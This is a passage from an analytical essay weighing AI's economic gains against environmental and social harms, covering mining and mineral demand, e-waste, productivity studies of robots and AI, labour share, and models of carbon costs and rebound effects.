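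Very little of this harm can be assigned to machines. Coffee, cocoa, palm oil, timber and fish dominate Lenzen's results. The example closest to machinery is mining in the Democratic Republic of Congo and Ghana for metal that Finnish firms process and German carmakers use. This mining accounts for 8 of the 395 threats linked to German imports. Machines' share of the harm would be much larger if automation included the tractors and chainsaws that clear forest, but none of these models separates the effect of a chainsaw from the effect of demand for the timber.

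### Mines on the map

Mining is the part of this trade that machines depend on most directly. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Revealing Hidden Biodiversity Footprints Embedded in Global Mining Supply Chains*, started from satellite images of 44,929 mining areas, which cover 101,583 square kilometres, about the size of Iceland. For each spot they estimated

harm per hectare = loss of local wildlife × rarity of the species that live there

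The loss is calculated by comparing the mined land with the vegetation that would grow there without people. Rarity depends on the share of a species' range that the site contains. A mine covering one square kilometre takes up 2 per cent of the range of a lizard that lives on 50 square kilometres, but almost none of the range of a bird that lives across a continent.

Their total is nearly twice earlier estimates. Indonesia, New Caledonia, Australia, Brazil and Peru account for 57 per cent of it. Coal, precious metals, nickel, iron and copper account for 82 per cent. Because of trade, 77 per cent of the harm occurs outside the country whose people buy the final product. Australia is one of the damaged countries and China is one of the largest buyers, so this is not the same as a transfer from South to North.

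Mining is a small cause of species loss compared with farming and forestry. Industrial mines directly destroyed 3,264 square kilometres of forest between 2000 and 2019. The satellite figures miss the settlements and power plants built around mines, and any toxic pollution that flows downstream. Sonter, Dade and colleagues (2020), in *Renewable energy production will exacerbate mining threats to biodiversity*, estimated that mining could influence 50 million square kilometres, about 500 times the area that Yu's team mapped. The larger figure covers land where harm is possible, but most of that land has no mine on it, so the figure is a poor measure of how much harm has happened.

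### How much of the ore goes into computers

The International Energy Agency (IEA) has estimated data centres' demand for minerals in 2030 as a share of world demand in 2024. The Oregon Group's *AI data centers to drive 2% of global copper demand by 2030*, an investors' page, gives the IEA's figures as 2 per cent for copper and silicon, 3 per cent for rare earths and 11 per cent for gallium. The extra demand for gallium may open few new mines, because gallium is mostly a by-product of producing other metals.

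Computing matters less for lithium and cobalt, the minerals that appear most often in accounts of AI's damage. IEA's *Global Critical Minerals Outlook 2026* (2026) reports that battery demand grew by over 35 per cent in 2025 and passed 1.5 terawatt-hours, mostly because of electric vehicles and grid storage. Data centres drew about 51 gigawatts on average that year, based on the electricity total from Aczel's team. They keep batteries to bridge power cuts, and fifteen minutes of backup for all of them would take about 13 gigawatt-hours, less than 1 per cent of annual battery demand. Some new sites are adding much larger batteries, so the share may grow, but for now lithium mines mainly supply the car industry.

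### Flamingos in Chile and cobalt in Kolwezi

The Salar de Atacama is a salt flat in one of the driest parts of Chile. Companies pump salty water from beneath it into open ponds, where evaporation concentrates the lithium. *Climate change and lithium mining influence flamingo abundance in the Lithium Triangle* (Gutiérrez, Moore and colleagues, 2022) compares some 30 years of flamingo counts with satellite measurements of surface water on salt lakes in the Chilean Andes. Across the region, flamingo numbers rose and fell with the water and the birds' food supply, without a long-term trend. At the Salar de Atacama, two of the three species declined by about a tenth over 11 years as mining grew.

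The comparison with other salt lakes makes it unlikely that weather alone explains the decline. But these findings come from one mining district, and flamingos can fly elsewhere, so a smaller flock at the Atacama doesn't mean the species has lost as many birds.

In the cobalt-mining areas of the Democratic Republic of Congo, the better evidence concerns people. Residents of Kasulo, a neighbourhood in Kolwezi, found ore under their houses and began digging for it by hand. Banza Lubaba Nkulu, Casas and colleagues (2018), in *Sustainability of artisanal mining of cobalt in DR Congo*, tested people there and in a nearby area without mining. The Kasulo residents had much more cobalt in their urine and blood. The gap was widest among children, who had not chosen to mine but were exposed to the dust at home. They also showed signs of DNA damage. The study was small and measured exposure, so it can't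 show how many people will fall ill.

### Unequal exchange

Writers on unequal exchange have cases like these in mind when they claim that trade moves resources to rich countries and leaves environmental damage in poor ones without equal payment. Hickel, Dorninger and colleagues (2022), in *Imperialist appropriation in the world economy*, estimate the size of this transfer by tracing the materials and labour contained in traded goods, much as Lenzen traced threats to species. They estimate that in 2015 the North received a net 12 billion tonnes of raw materials and 188 million person-years of labour from the South. They value this transfer, together with land and energy, at $10.8 trillion.

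The dollar figure depends on Northern prices. If a worker in the South earns $3 for an hour that would cost $30 in the North, the method values the hour at $30 and counts the $27 difference as a loss to the South. Critics can object that Northern workers often have better machines and produce more per hour, so some of the gap reflects productivity. Supporters can reply that many export mines and factories in the South use the same machines as Northern ones. The estimate in tonnes is therefore more reliable than the estimate in dollars.

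Another objection is that footprints leave out the income and jobs that exporting countries gain. Lenzen's team accepts that damaging industries may be vital to employment where people have few alternatives. Marco Sakai, in a reply to their paper reported in Mongabay's *Wealthy consumption threatens species in developing countries* (2012), argued that poorer countries may need help to produce more sustainably while raising living standards. The vanilla farmers' case suggests that buyers who simply stop buying could do harm.

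Exporters sometimes have some power over the market. The Congolese government has imposed quotas on cobalt exports. The IEA now expects cobalt supply to fall more than 25 per cent short of demand by 2035, up from just over 15 per cent in its previous forecast. A shortage of that size usually raises the price.

The income poor countries earn from the trade is a strong argument against the idea that they would be better off without it, but a much weaker justification for the damage. A quota or a higher price brings money to the treasury and the mining companies, and nothing guarantees that any of it reaches a family in Kasulo. People also have little choice when they would have no income without digging under their houses. Footprints show where resources come from and where wildlife suffers, but they can't show whether a country lost on the exchange, because they leave out what it earned.

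### What happens to old servers

Both Purdue models find that disposal does little harm to species, but they assume that recyclers, incinerators and controlled landfills handle the old equipment. FABRIC's recycling figures even come from a study of the Fairphone 5, a smartphone marketed as easy to repair.

Aczel's team projects that AI will produce 2.5 million tonnes of electronic waste a year by 2030, which matches the top of a range that Peng Wang and colleagues published in 2024. Wang's team estimated how much hardware language models would need and when firms would discard it, under four growth scenarios, according to Scimex's *Generative AI could create 1,000 times more e-waste by 2030*. Cosmos' *AI has a looming e-waste problem* gives 2,600 tonnes for 2023 and a total of 1.2 to 5 million tonnes up to 2030. Reusing and recycling equipment could cut the waste by 16 to 86 per cent. One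 of the researchers told DW that the 2.5 million figure assumes no such measures. DW's photo caption gives the 5 million total as an annual figure, which is twice the highest annual estimate.

Even 2.5 million tonnes is hard to believe. To reach it from 2,600 tonnes, the waste would have to grow about 2.7-fold every year for seven years. A full rack of recent AI servers weighs about 1.4 tonnes and draws about 120 kilowatts, so 2.5 million tonnes would be 1.8 million racks drawing over 200 gigawatts. Aczel's team projects that all the world's data centres will draw 108 gigawatts on average in 2030, so firms would have to scrap machines that draw almost twice that in one year. Older servers weigh more per kilowatt, and cooling equipment and batteries add weight, but these differences probably aren't enough to close the gap. The lower scenarios are more plausible. The world discarded 62 million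 tonnes of electronics in 2022, by the UN's count, so the highest projection would add about 4 per cent.

The harm from electronic waste depends much more on who dismantles it than on the tonnage. Guiyu, a town in southern China, was for years one of the world's largest sites for dismantling foreign and Chinese electronics, much of it in family workshops where people melted circuit boards over open heat. In *Elevated Blood Lead Levels of Children in Guiyu*, Huo, Peng and colleagues (2007) tested children under six there and in a neighbouring town that did not dismantle electronics. The Guiyu children averaged 15.3 micrograms of lead per decilitre of blood, compared with 9.9 in the other town. Levels were above 10 micrograms, then the usual threshold for concern, in 82 per cent of the Guiyu children and 38 per cent of the others.

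Lead harms children's brains, so this is among the best-measured injuries at any stage of a computer's life. None of the lead came from AI servers, which hardly existed then. The two towns can also differ in other ways, though the neighbouring children's own high levels suggest that the region had other sources of lead. Large cloud companies can send old equipment to a proper recycler much more easily than households can, because they own their machines until they retire them. Servers that they sell second-hand are harder to track.

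## Experiments and statistics on productivity: how large the gains are and who receives them

People accept mines, power stations and scrapyards, or impose them on others, because machines raise output. Economists measure this productivity gain at three levels. In a controlled test, researchers give a tool to randomly chosen workers and compare them with workers who don't have it. This shows clearly what the tool did, but only for the task tested. Data on firms, industries or regions show whether faster work leads to more sales or lower costs, though the firms that buy machines often differ from those that don't. National statistics divide a country's output by its hours of work, which combines the effects of every cause and can't separate them.

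A large productivity gain on one task can produce only a small gain in national output. Suppose software cuts the time a clerk needs to write letters by 30 per cent. If letters take up 4 hours of a 40-hour week, the clerk saves 1.2 hours, or 3 per cent of the week. If the clerk spends half of that time on useful work, their output rises by 1.5 per cent. If a fifth of the workforce has a job like this, national output rises by 0.3 per cent.

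Other gains to a single firm or worker do not raise total output. A shop with better product descriptions may take customers from another shop, and a programmer who writes code faster may have to wait for a colleague to approve it. Some improvements also don't show up in the statistics, such as when a hospital writes clearer letters but sends the same number.

### Robots and the people they replaced

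Car factories bought robots decades before chatbots existed, so researchers have had longer to study their effects. *Robots at Work* (Graetz and Michaels, 2018) compared industries in 17 rich countries from 1993 to 2007. Because an industry that is already growing may buy more robots, the study used an outside factor to estimate the effect of robots, namely how much an industry's workers did tasks that robots could later do.

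Two economists estimate that robots added about 0.36 percentage points a year to the growth of output per hour, or roughly 5 per cent over the period they studied. A common estimate for steam power in Britain is similar, at about 0.35 points a year, but those gains lasted longer, from 1850 to 1910. Robots also lowered the prices of what the industries sold, so customers received part of the gain. In *Estimating the impact of robots on productivity and employment*, a plain-language account of their work, the economists also report that wages rose and total hours did not change significantly.

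Acemoglu and Restrepo (2020), in *Robots and Jobs*, studied places instead. They divided the United States into commuting zones, areas within which most people both live and work, and calculated

exposure to robots = sum over industries of (industry's share of local jobs × robots added per thousand workers in that industry)

If a fifth of a town's workers make cars and the car industry adds 10 robots per thousand workers, the car industry alone gives the town an exposure of 2 robots per thousand workers. The robot figures came largely from European countries, where factories were not responding to local conditions in places like Ohio. The most exposed areas were doing no better or worse than others before 1990, which makes the comparison more convincing.

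Nationally, one more robot per thousand workers lowered the share of people in work by 0.2 percentage points and wages by 0.42 per cent. That is a little over three jobs lost per robot. The local loss was larger, at 5.6 jobs per robot in the 2017 version of Acemoglu and Restrepo's paper, because the national figure includes other areas' gains from cheaper goods.

| | Graetz and Michaels | Acemoglu and Restrepo |
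|---|---|---|
| What they compared | Industries in 17 countries | Areas of the United States |
| Output per hour | +0.36 points a year | Not measured |
| Wages | Rose | Fell 0.42% per extra robot per thousand workers |
| Employment | No significant change in total hours | Share of people in work fell 0.2 points per extra robot per thousand workers |

The two results conflict less than the table suggests. A study of industries measures the pay of people who still work beside the robots, while a study of places also includes people who lost their jobs and the effect of their job search on everyone else's pay. The studies also cover different countries, and European workers may have had more power to claim a share of the gain. Both results are consistent with a gain in output and a lasting loss for some towns.

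### AI in controlled tests

Some of the best evidence on AI and productivity comes from customer service, because companies already log every conversation. In *Generative AI at Work*, Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond (2025) followed more than 5,000 support agents as a software company gave them an AI assistant in stages. Agents with the tool resolved 15 per cent more problems an hour. The newest and least skilled agents gained about twice that, while the best gained little.

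*Generative AI in Action* (2026), a field experiment at the Chinese retailer Alibaba, found that a generative AI assistant made customer service agents faster and raised customers' ratings, but customers came back about as often with the same problem. The measured gain therefore depends on whether one looks at speed or at solved problems. The tool narrowed the gap in ratings between weaker and stronger agents, although it disrupted the work of some of the strongest.

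Fang, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Generative AI and Sales Productivity*, ran experiments with millions of users on an international shopping platform. The effect on sales ranged from undetectable to a 16.3 per cent increase, depending on where in the business the platform used AI. The gains were largest where AI improved most on what the platform already did. Some of the extra sales may have come from other shops, so these figures are an upper limit on the gain to the wider economy.

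People also judge their own gains poorly. In early 2025 METR, an American organisation that tests AI models, randomly allowed or forbade AI on each of 246 tasks done by 16 experienced programmers. They took 19 per cent longer with AI but believed it had made them 20 per cent faster. That result is out of date. When METR repeated the experiment with newer tools, the returning programmers appeared to be faster with AI, but the estimate was unreliable because many programmers avoided tasks they might have to do without it.

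Experiments disagree about which workers gain most. In *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?*, Cruces, Fernández Meijide and Galiani (2026) gave 1,174 adults a business problem. AI helped everyone and helped less-educated people most, but education still mattered in a follow-up task without AI. In *Generative AI and the Productivity Divide*, Anand and Idan (2026) asked people to teach themselves a technical subject and found that the gains depended on how well they could question the AI and check its answers. People who did this poorly gained little or did worse.

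A trial with 640 small-business owners in Kenya had a similar result. Otis and colleagues gave some of the owners an AI adviser and found no average effect on their businesses, but the stronger businesses did about 15 per cent better and the weaker ones about 8 per cent worse. Studies probably disagree about who gains because they test different types of task. When AI supplies a good answer to a routine question, the least skilled benefit most. When its advice may be wrong, people need enough knowledge to judge it, so those who already have that knowledge benefit more.

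### AI in firms

The gains look smaller across whole firms. *AI adoption, productivity and employment* (Aldasoro, Pal and colleagues, 2026) estimates that AI raised output per worker by 4 per cent, using data on more than 12,000 firms in the European Union and the United States. Because productive firms may be quicker to adopt AI, the researchers predicted each European firm's adoption from that of similar American firms. They attribute the gain to more capital per worker, mostly in medium and large firms, and find that AI did not cut jobs in the short run.

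*AI Adoption in S&P 500 Firms* (2026), by contrast, found that among America's largest listed companies, those that had adopted AI more deeply did not consistently earn more revenue per employee between 2016 and 2025. This comparison is weaker than the European one because it does not separate the effect of AI from other differences between firms, such as the possibility that companies with less productive staff were keener to try it.

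Managers also report modest effects. Ivan Yotzov, Nicholas Bloom and colleagues surveyed almost 6,000 executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. According to People Matters, a trade publication for personnel managers, 69 per cent of the firms used AI, but about 90 per cent had seen no measurable effect on productivity or staffing. By summer 2026, 78 per cent of firms in a larger group of countries were using AI. Executives' own use had risen from 1.5 to 2.1 hours a week, still about a twentieth of a working week.

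Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence, Productivity, and the Workforce*, asked 734 American executives where their gains came from. They mostly named new products and higher demand, not lower costs. Most of their firms had only bought AI subscriptions. In a column on the survey, Sparks, Meyer and colleagues note that the gains executives perceive are larger than the measured gains. The gap may reflect a delay, since new products take time to sell, or the same optimism that misled METR's programmers.

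### Forecasts

Two early forecasts still frame much of the debate. In 2023 the bank Goldman Sachs predicted that generative AI would raise world output by 7 per cent over ten years and add about 1.5 percentage points a year to American productivity growth. In 2024 Daron Acemoglu, the economist who co-wrote the robot study, calculated a far smaller gain:

gain = share of the economy's tasks that AI takes on × average saving on those tasks

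Acemoglu estimated that AI would affect 4.6 per cent of tasks and cut their costs by an average of 14.4 per cent. Multiplying the two gives a productivity gain of 0.66 per cent over ten years. The formula is sound for small changes, but the 4.6 per cent was a judgement about what AI could do profitably, based on studies of early models. The estimate also leaves out new products, which the executives in Baslandze's study named as a main source of their gains.

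| Forecast | Made in | Gain | Roughly, per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goldman Sachs, United States | 2023 | 1.5 points a year for ten years | 1.5 points |
| Acemoglu, United States | 2024 | 0.66% over ten years | 0.07 points |
| Penn Wharton Budget Model, United States | 2025 | 1.5% by 2035 | 0.15 points |
| Executives in four countries | 2026 | 1.4% over three years | 0.5 points |

The Penn Wharton Budget Model, from a research group at the University of Pennsylvania, applies Acemoglu's approach to a larger share of tasks. The executives' figure, from Yotzov's survey, is the newest of the four, but it adds up hopes for individual firms, some of which will gain at the expense of others. Acemoglu's figure measures only the change in how much a given amount of labour and capital produces, so it leaves out the effect of giving workers more machines.

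It is reasonable to expect AI to add 0.1 to 0.5 percentage points to annual productivity growth over the next few years, a gain in the same range as that from industrial robots. The longer run is much less certain, because these estimates all assume that AI does a limited set of tasks, and that set is growing quickly. A few economists have modelled economies that grow by more than 70 per cent a year, according to the Minneapolis Fed's *How is AI influencing interest rates?* (2026).

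### The American totals

American output per hour rose by 2.4 per cent in the year to the third quarter of 2026, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026). The bureau's first estimate, published as *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent*, was 2.1 per cent. The 0.3-point revision is more than half the yearly gain that executives expect from AI, so the expected gain would be hard to see in a single year's data.

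The 2.4 per cent figure is not unusual either. Output per hour has grown by 2.3 per cent a year since the end of 2019, faster than the 1.5 per cent of the previous business cycle but close to the average of 2.2 per cent since 1947. Mary Daly, president of the San Francisco branch of the Federal Reserve (the US central bank), compared AI with earlier technologies in *Keynote Remarks by Mary C. Daly at SIEPR's Policy Forum* (2026). Electrification produced a long productivity boom and the internet produced a smaller one. AI has not yet matched either.

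Some of the recent growth may come from building AI rather than using it. A data centre sells a lot of computing with very few staff, so it raises average national output per hour even if its customers gain nothing. Philip Jefferson, the Federal Reserve's vice chair, said in November 2026 that AI investment was pushing up demand and inflation, and that productivity gains might come "in the future" (Schneider, *Fed's Jefferson says AI boosting inflation*, 2026).

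### Owners and workers

The labour share is the part of income that goes to workers as pay and benefits. In the third quarter of 2026, employees received 49.6 per cent of American gross domestic income, the total people and firms earn from production. According to the International Business Times' *Workers Are Getting Their Smallest Share of America's Growing Economy* (2026), 2026 is on course to be the first year that this share falls below half since records began in 1929. The Bureau of Labor Statistics puts the labour share at 52.7 per cent for the same quarter, the lowest since its series began in 1947. Its figure is higher because it covers only businesses outside farming and counts the work of the self-employed.

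Workers' pay can rise even when their share of income falls. Hourly pay rose by 4.2 per cent over the year, or 0.7 per cent after inflation, while output per hour rose by 2.4 per cent. At corporations outside finance, profit per unit of output rose by 18.7 per cent and labour cost per unit fell by 0.8 per cent, so owners received most of that year's gain. In an economy of about $33 trillion, each percentage point of income that moves from workers to owners is about $330 billion a year.

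AI can't have started the decline in the labour share, which was falling long before ChatGPT appeared. The share held between 60 and 65 per cent from the Second World War until early this century, according to Reuters' *Fed's Barr* (2026). Economists have blamed robots, imports, weaker unions and the growing market power of large firms. Michael Barr, a Federal Reserve governor, said that AI had displaced relatively few workers so far, though it might already be replacing younger ones in some sectors. He thought much would depend on whether AI becomes a cheap commodity, as the internet did, or stays under the control of a few winning companies.

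The few direct measurements suggest that workers have received little of the gains. Humlum and Vestergaard (2025), in *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects*, linked surveys of 25,000 Danish workers to their pay records. People who used chatbots saved about 3 per cent of their working time, but only 3 to 7 per cent of the resulting gain reached them as higher pay. The rest went to employers, or to the workers as an easier day, which pay records don't show.

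Profits go mainly to the rich, because the wealthiest tenth of American households own nearly nine-tenths of the shares that households hold. Spending on AI is also concentrated, with 2 per cent of firms accounting for more than half of it. A cleaner with no savings who lives near a power station gains from AI mainly as a customer, if prices fall or free services improve.

National statistics barely count these customer gains. Collis and Brynjolfsson asked Americans in 2025 how much they would want to be paid to give up generative AI for a month. Scaled up to all users, the answers imply a benefit of $97 billion a year, most of it from services that people use for free. Such answers are rough, but the benefit goes to users rather than shareholders.

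### Hosting regions and distant users

Data centres bring their host counties some income and higher house prices, but most of the gain from computing goes to its users, who can be anywhere. The gains are therefore farther from the damage than they were with older machines. A Victorian cotton mill polluted the town whose residents it employed, whereas a server hall in Virginia may help an accountant in Madrid, while people downwind of its power stations gain no more than other users of the service.

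Nearly all AI computing capacity is in China and the United States, but Aldasoro's team found productivity gains in European firms, which mostly rent what they use. A country can evidently benefit from AI without hosting much of the computing capacity. According to the same study, the firms needed size, along with software, data and trained staff, to benefit. These are scarcer in poor countries than in Europe.

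### Rich and poor countries

In *Gen-AI: Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Work*, an International Monetary Fund study, Cazzaniga and colleagues (2024) estimated that AI could do or help with tasks in about 60 per cent of jobs in advanced economies, 40 per cent in emerging ones and 26 per cent in low-income countries, where more people farm, build or sell in markets.

Exposure to AI measures both opportunity and danger. In advanced economies, AI seems likely to help workers in about half of the exposed jobs and to take over important tasks in the rest. In low-income countries, 26 per cent of jobs are exposed, but AI seems likely to help workers in only 8 per cent of all jobs. Workers there are less likely to lose their jobs to AI soon, but also less likely to become more productive.

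Use of generative AI is also uneven. Microsoft estimated that 24.7 per cent of working-age people in the global North used it in the second half of 2025, compared with 14.1 per cent in the global South. Cost is one obstacle. In a country where the average income is $1,000 a year, a $20 monthly subscription would take nearly a quarter of it. Free versions help only people who have a phone, an internet connection and a language that the model handles well.

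Even if countries used automation equally, richer countries would gain more money per person from it. A 1 per cent rise in output is worth $600 a year per person where output is $60,000 a person, and $10 where it is $1,000. The smaller gain gives a poor country little to spend on water treatment or flood defences.

AI suppliers' income goes mainly to a few countries. When a firm in Nairobi pays for an AI service, most of the fee goes to the American or Chinese company that runs the model. If the service is worth more to the firm than it costs, Kenya gains only the difference, while the United States gains as both a user and a seller of AI.

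### Measured gains in poor countries

Some uses of AI reach poor people without their having to buy anything. In 2025 India's agriculture ministry sent about 38 million farmers AI-based forecasts of the monsoon's arrival, up to four weeks ahead. Farmers can lose their seed if they sow before the rains have properly set in, and they harvest less if they wait too long. The forecasts correctly predicted a long pause in the monsoon's advance that year.

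The best evidence that such forecasts change farmers' decisions comes from an earlier trial that did not depend on the new AI models. Burlig, Jina and colleagues randomly chose some of 250 villages in Telangana, in southern India, and gave farmers there long-range monsoon forecasts. Farmers who learned that the rains would come later than they expected planted less land, while those who received good news spent more on seed and fertiliser. A better forecast should therefore be worth money to them, but nobody has yet measured how much the 2025 messages added to harvests.

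In Benin City, Nigeria, a World Bank trial gave secondary-school pupils six weeks of after-school lessons with an AI tutor and a teacher. They scored about 0.3 standard deviations higher than pupils outside the programme, a large effect for so short a course. The comparison group had no extra lessons, so some of the improvement may have come from the additional teaching rather than the AI.

Weather forecasting also does very little environmental damage relative to its benefits. The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts reports that its AI system uses about a thousandth as much energy per forecast as its conventional model, and one forecast can serve every farmer in a region.

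## Models that set the gains against the harms

Muller attributes to AI 15 per cent of the $24.6 billion of damage that American data centres cause a year, or $3.7 billion, and compares this with what AI might add to output. The damage is 2.4 per cent of the gain if AI raises American GDP by 0.5 per cent, or about $154 billion, and 12 per cent if AI raises it by only 0.1 per cent.

### Muller's ratio with other assumptions

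An AI share of 15 per cent is at the low end for 2025. In *Code, carbon, kilowatts*, the insurer Allianz attributes 15 to 21 per cent of data centres' carbon dioxide emissions that year to AI, or 43 to 60 million of 286 million tonnes. Aczel's team expects AI's share of data centres' electricity to reach 40 per cent by 2030. By then many of the sites that Muller lists as planned should be running, and he estimates that they would cause another $20.8 billion of damage a year.

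The table recalculates his ratio with these figures. The last row also raises the price of carbon from $190 to $1,200 a tonne, the value implied by Burke's attribution study, and assumes that planned sites have the same mix of greenhouse gases and air pollution as existing ones.

| What counts as AI's damage | Damage a year ($ billion) | Share of gain if AI adds 0.5% to GDP | Share of gain if AI adds 0.1% to GDP |
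|---|---|---|---|
| 15% of the 2025 damage (Muller) | 3.7 | 2.4% | 12% |
| 40% of the 2025 damage | 9.8 | 6.4% | 32% |
| 40% of the 2025 damage and of planned sites' damage | 18.2 | 12% | 59% |
| The same, with carbon at $1,200 a tonne | 97 | 63% | 314% |

The most alarming figures compare the damage in about 2030 with a gain smaller than most forecasts for that time. Acemoglu's forecast of a 0.66 per cent gain over ten years is one of the most sceptical, yet the damage in the third row is 9 per cent of that gain, or 48 per cent with carbon at $1,200 a tonne. The gain therefore exceeds the counted harm under most reasonable assumptions, but the harm is negligible only if the carbon price is low or AI's gains are large.

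The International Monetary Fund's *Power Hungry* (Bogmans, Gomez-Gonzalez and colleagues, 2025) made a similar comparison for the whole world. It estimated that the AI boom would raise global carbon emissions by 1.2 per cent under current policies if renewable power and transmission lines grow slowly. According to the trade magazine Modern Power Systems, the fund valued the extra emissions up to 2030 at $50.7 billion to $66.3 billion and judged this smaller than the income from half a percentage point of extra growth a year. The fund used a carbon price of only $39 a tonne, and at $1,200 the cost would be $1.6 trillion to $2 trillion. Half a point of extra growth in a world economy of about $115 trillion would add roughly $8.6 trillion of output over five years, so the gain would still be at least four times as large.

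Muller's ratio omits some harms, such as those to water and wildlife, and some benefits, such as free chatbots and the gains of foreign customers. It also omits the emissions from any extra production that AI brings about in the economy, which is less obvious but could be the largest omission.

The United States emits about 4.5 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide a year. At $190 a tonne, that does $850 billion of damage, or nearly 3 cents for every dollar of GDP. If AI added 0.5 per cent to GDP and that extra output were as carbon-intensive as the average, its emissions would do slightly more damage than Muller attributes to AI's computing. At $1,200 a tonne, the damage would be about 17 cents per extra dollar of output. The world economy emits more carbon per dollar than America's, so the global figures are about 6 cents at $190 a tonne and nearly 40 cents at $1,200.

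### The rebound effect

The rebound effect is the extra use that follows when greater efficiency makes something cheaper, which cancels part or all of the saving. He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AI adoption induces divergent net energy changes across economic sectors*, calculate the result for each sector as

change in energy use = adoption × energy exposed to AI × [(1 − η)(1 + ε) − 1] + energy for new services

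where η is the share of energy that AI saves per unit of activity and ε is the rise in activity. Suppose AI lets a haulier deliver each parcel with 20 per cent less fuel. If lower prices bring 10 per cent more deliveries, the haulier burns 0.8 × 1.1 = 0.88 of the old amount and saves 12 per cent instead of 20. At 25 per cent more deliveries the saving disappears, and at 40 per cent more the haulier burns 12 per cent more fuel than before.

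Economists call this a direct rebound because people use more of the thing that became cheaper. AI may be an example. According to the IEA's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*, the energy used per AI task has recently fallen at least tenfold a year, yet AI-focused data centres used 50 per cent more electricity in 2025 than in 2024. Rebound doesn't account for all of that growth, because many people were trying AI for the first time, and tools that make videos or carry out long tasks can use hundreds or thousands of times as much energy as a short text reply.

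In an indirect rebound, people spend the money they save on something else. A driver who saves money with an electric car may spend it on a flight. Schön and colleagues describe a version involving time, in which a household robot frees hours that its owner spends shopping or travelling. When a technology raises productivity throughout the economy, incomes rise and so does the demand for energy. This economy-wide rebound matters most for weighing AI's gains against its harms, because it grows with the gains.

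He and colleagues estimate that if American firms used AI for all the work it could in principle do, energy use would fall slightly in commercial buildings but rise in industry and transport. The total would rise by 2.16 quadrillion British thermal units a year, or about 630 terawatt-hours, more than three times what American data centres used in 2023. Offices would save energy because cheaper office work creates little demand for more heated floor space. Industry and transport would use more because factory goods and freight sell in larger quantities when they are cheaper.

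This estimate is probably too high. No one has measured rebound from AI in these sectors, so the team borrowed ranges from studies of other technologies. The middle of those ranges implies that AI would cut energy per unit of freight activity by about 20 per cent and raise freight activity by about 70 per cent. Yet the team also cites a long-run rebound of about 32 per cent for road transport, which, as rebound is usually defined, would leave two-thirds of the saving intact. A more cautious conversion of the same evidence halves the team's total but still gives a rise.

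A study in *Environmental Research Letters* reached a much smaller figure. *AI Adoption in the U.S. Adds ~900,000 Tonnes of CO₂ Annually* (Giles, 2025), an article from the journal's publisher, reports that adopting AI across the American economy could add 896,000 tonnes of CO₂ a year, or 0.02 per cent of national emissions. Energy use in any one industry would rise by no more than 12 petajoules a year, about as much as the electricity used by 300,000 homes. At $190 a tonne, the extra emissions would do $170 million of damage. If the increase that He's team expects all came from natural gas, it would emit about 115 million tonnes, well over a hundred times as much.

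The two studies assume very different amounts of AI, so the truth could be anywhere between them. The smaller estimate seems closer for the next few years, because AI has so far mostly helped with office work, which uses little energy per dollar of output. The IEA similarly expects economic growth from AI to raise global energy demand by 1 to 4 per cent in 2035, less than the rise in output, because the growth will come mainly in services and in rich countries.

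### Robots, factories and power stations

Factory robots could likewise raise or lower emissions. Graetz and Michaels estimate that robots raised output by about 5 per cent over 14 years. To keep total emissions level, the industries would have needed to cut emissions per unit by nearly 5 per cent. A robot can save energy by spoiling fewer parts and working in an unheated hall, but it also draws power and lets the factory sell more. He et al. cite a meta-analysis (a study that pools earlier results) that found too little evidence to assume that efficiency gains reduce industry's total energy use.

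Some evidence on AI comes from comparing places over time, much as Acemoglu and Restrepo did with robots. Bonfiglioli and her co-authors (2026) found that emissions grew faster in localities more exposed to AI. Most of the difference came from increased economic activity. A shift towards cleaner industries offset little of it, and electricity generation became more carbon-intensive, especially at power plants near data centres.

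This is better evidence that rebound can outweigh savings than a simulation would be, because it uses actual emissions. But the comparison shows only that exposed places did worse than others. If a factory moved its work from one locality to another, emissions would fall in the first and rise in the second, and the method would still find a difference.

### AI in a model of the whole world economy

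Ye, Tol and Wang (2026), in *AI worsens climate change, integrated assessment shows*, weigh AI's gains against its climate harm in a single model. They start from Nordhaus's DICE-2023 model, in which output causes emissions, emissions cause warming, and warming reduces later output. They add AI as an investment that speeds up productivity growth and automates tasks but emits more carbon per dollar than other investment. In their model, AI also lowers emissions in other industries and helps people protect themselves from climate damage, for example through better flood warnings.

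The model covers two futures, one in which AI adds about as much to growth as computers and the internet did, and one in which it causes a new industrial revolution.

| | No AI | AI like the internet | AI like an industrial revolution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Growth in income per person in 2100 | 1.8% a year | 2.1% a year | 4.1% a year |
| Carbon dioxide emissions in 2100 (billion tonnes) | 61.8 | 76.2 | 111.1 |
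| Extra warming by 2100 | none | 0.1°C | 0.8°C |
| Share of AI's gains lost to climate costs, with weak climate policy | none | about 20% | about 25% |
| The same, if policy keeps warming below 2°C | none | 10.6% | 3.0% |
| The same, with the best carbon tax | none | 3.6% | 1.1% |

Ye's team estimates that, with weak policy, the climate costs are about a fifth to a quarter of the gains, roughly ten times the 2.4 per cent in Muller's central example. The estimates differ mainly because Ye's team counts the emissions from the extra output and the growth of computing over the whole century, while Muller counts one year of electricity. His low ratio is therefore a poor guide to the effect on the climate if AI makes the economy much larger.

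The carbon tax reduces the loss so much because it cuts emissions from the whole economy, not just from AI. It also makes AI a better investment, because a less damaged economy earns more from its machines. In the internet-like future, the best share of output to invest in AI in 2100 is 3.25 per cent under weak policy and 3.66 per cent under the tax.

Parts of the model favour AI. The size of AI's effect on people's ability to cope with climate damage is a guess based on few studies. Without that effect, the climate loss in the internet-like future would rise from 1.59 to 2.73 per cent of consumption, or from a fifth to about a third of the gains. DICE also uses a low estimate of climate damage, and Howard and Sterner's much higher one could cancel more than half of the gains.

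Other assumptions make AI look worse than it probably will be. In the industrial-revolution future, computing alone adds 40 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide a year by 2100, more than the world emits now. Emitting that much at today's average carbon intensity would take about three times the world's current electricity supply. Societies that rich would probably have built much cleaner power stations by then. The result for an internet-like AI is more believable and still shows a clear net gain for the world as a whole.

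### Carbon debt

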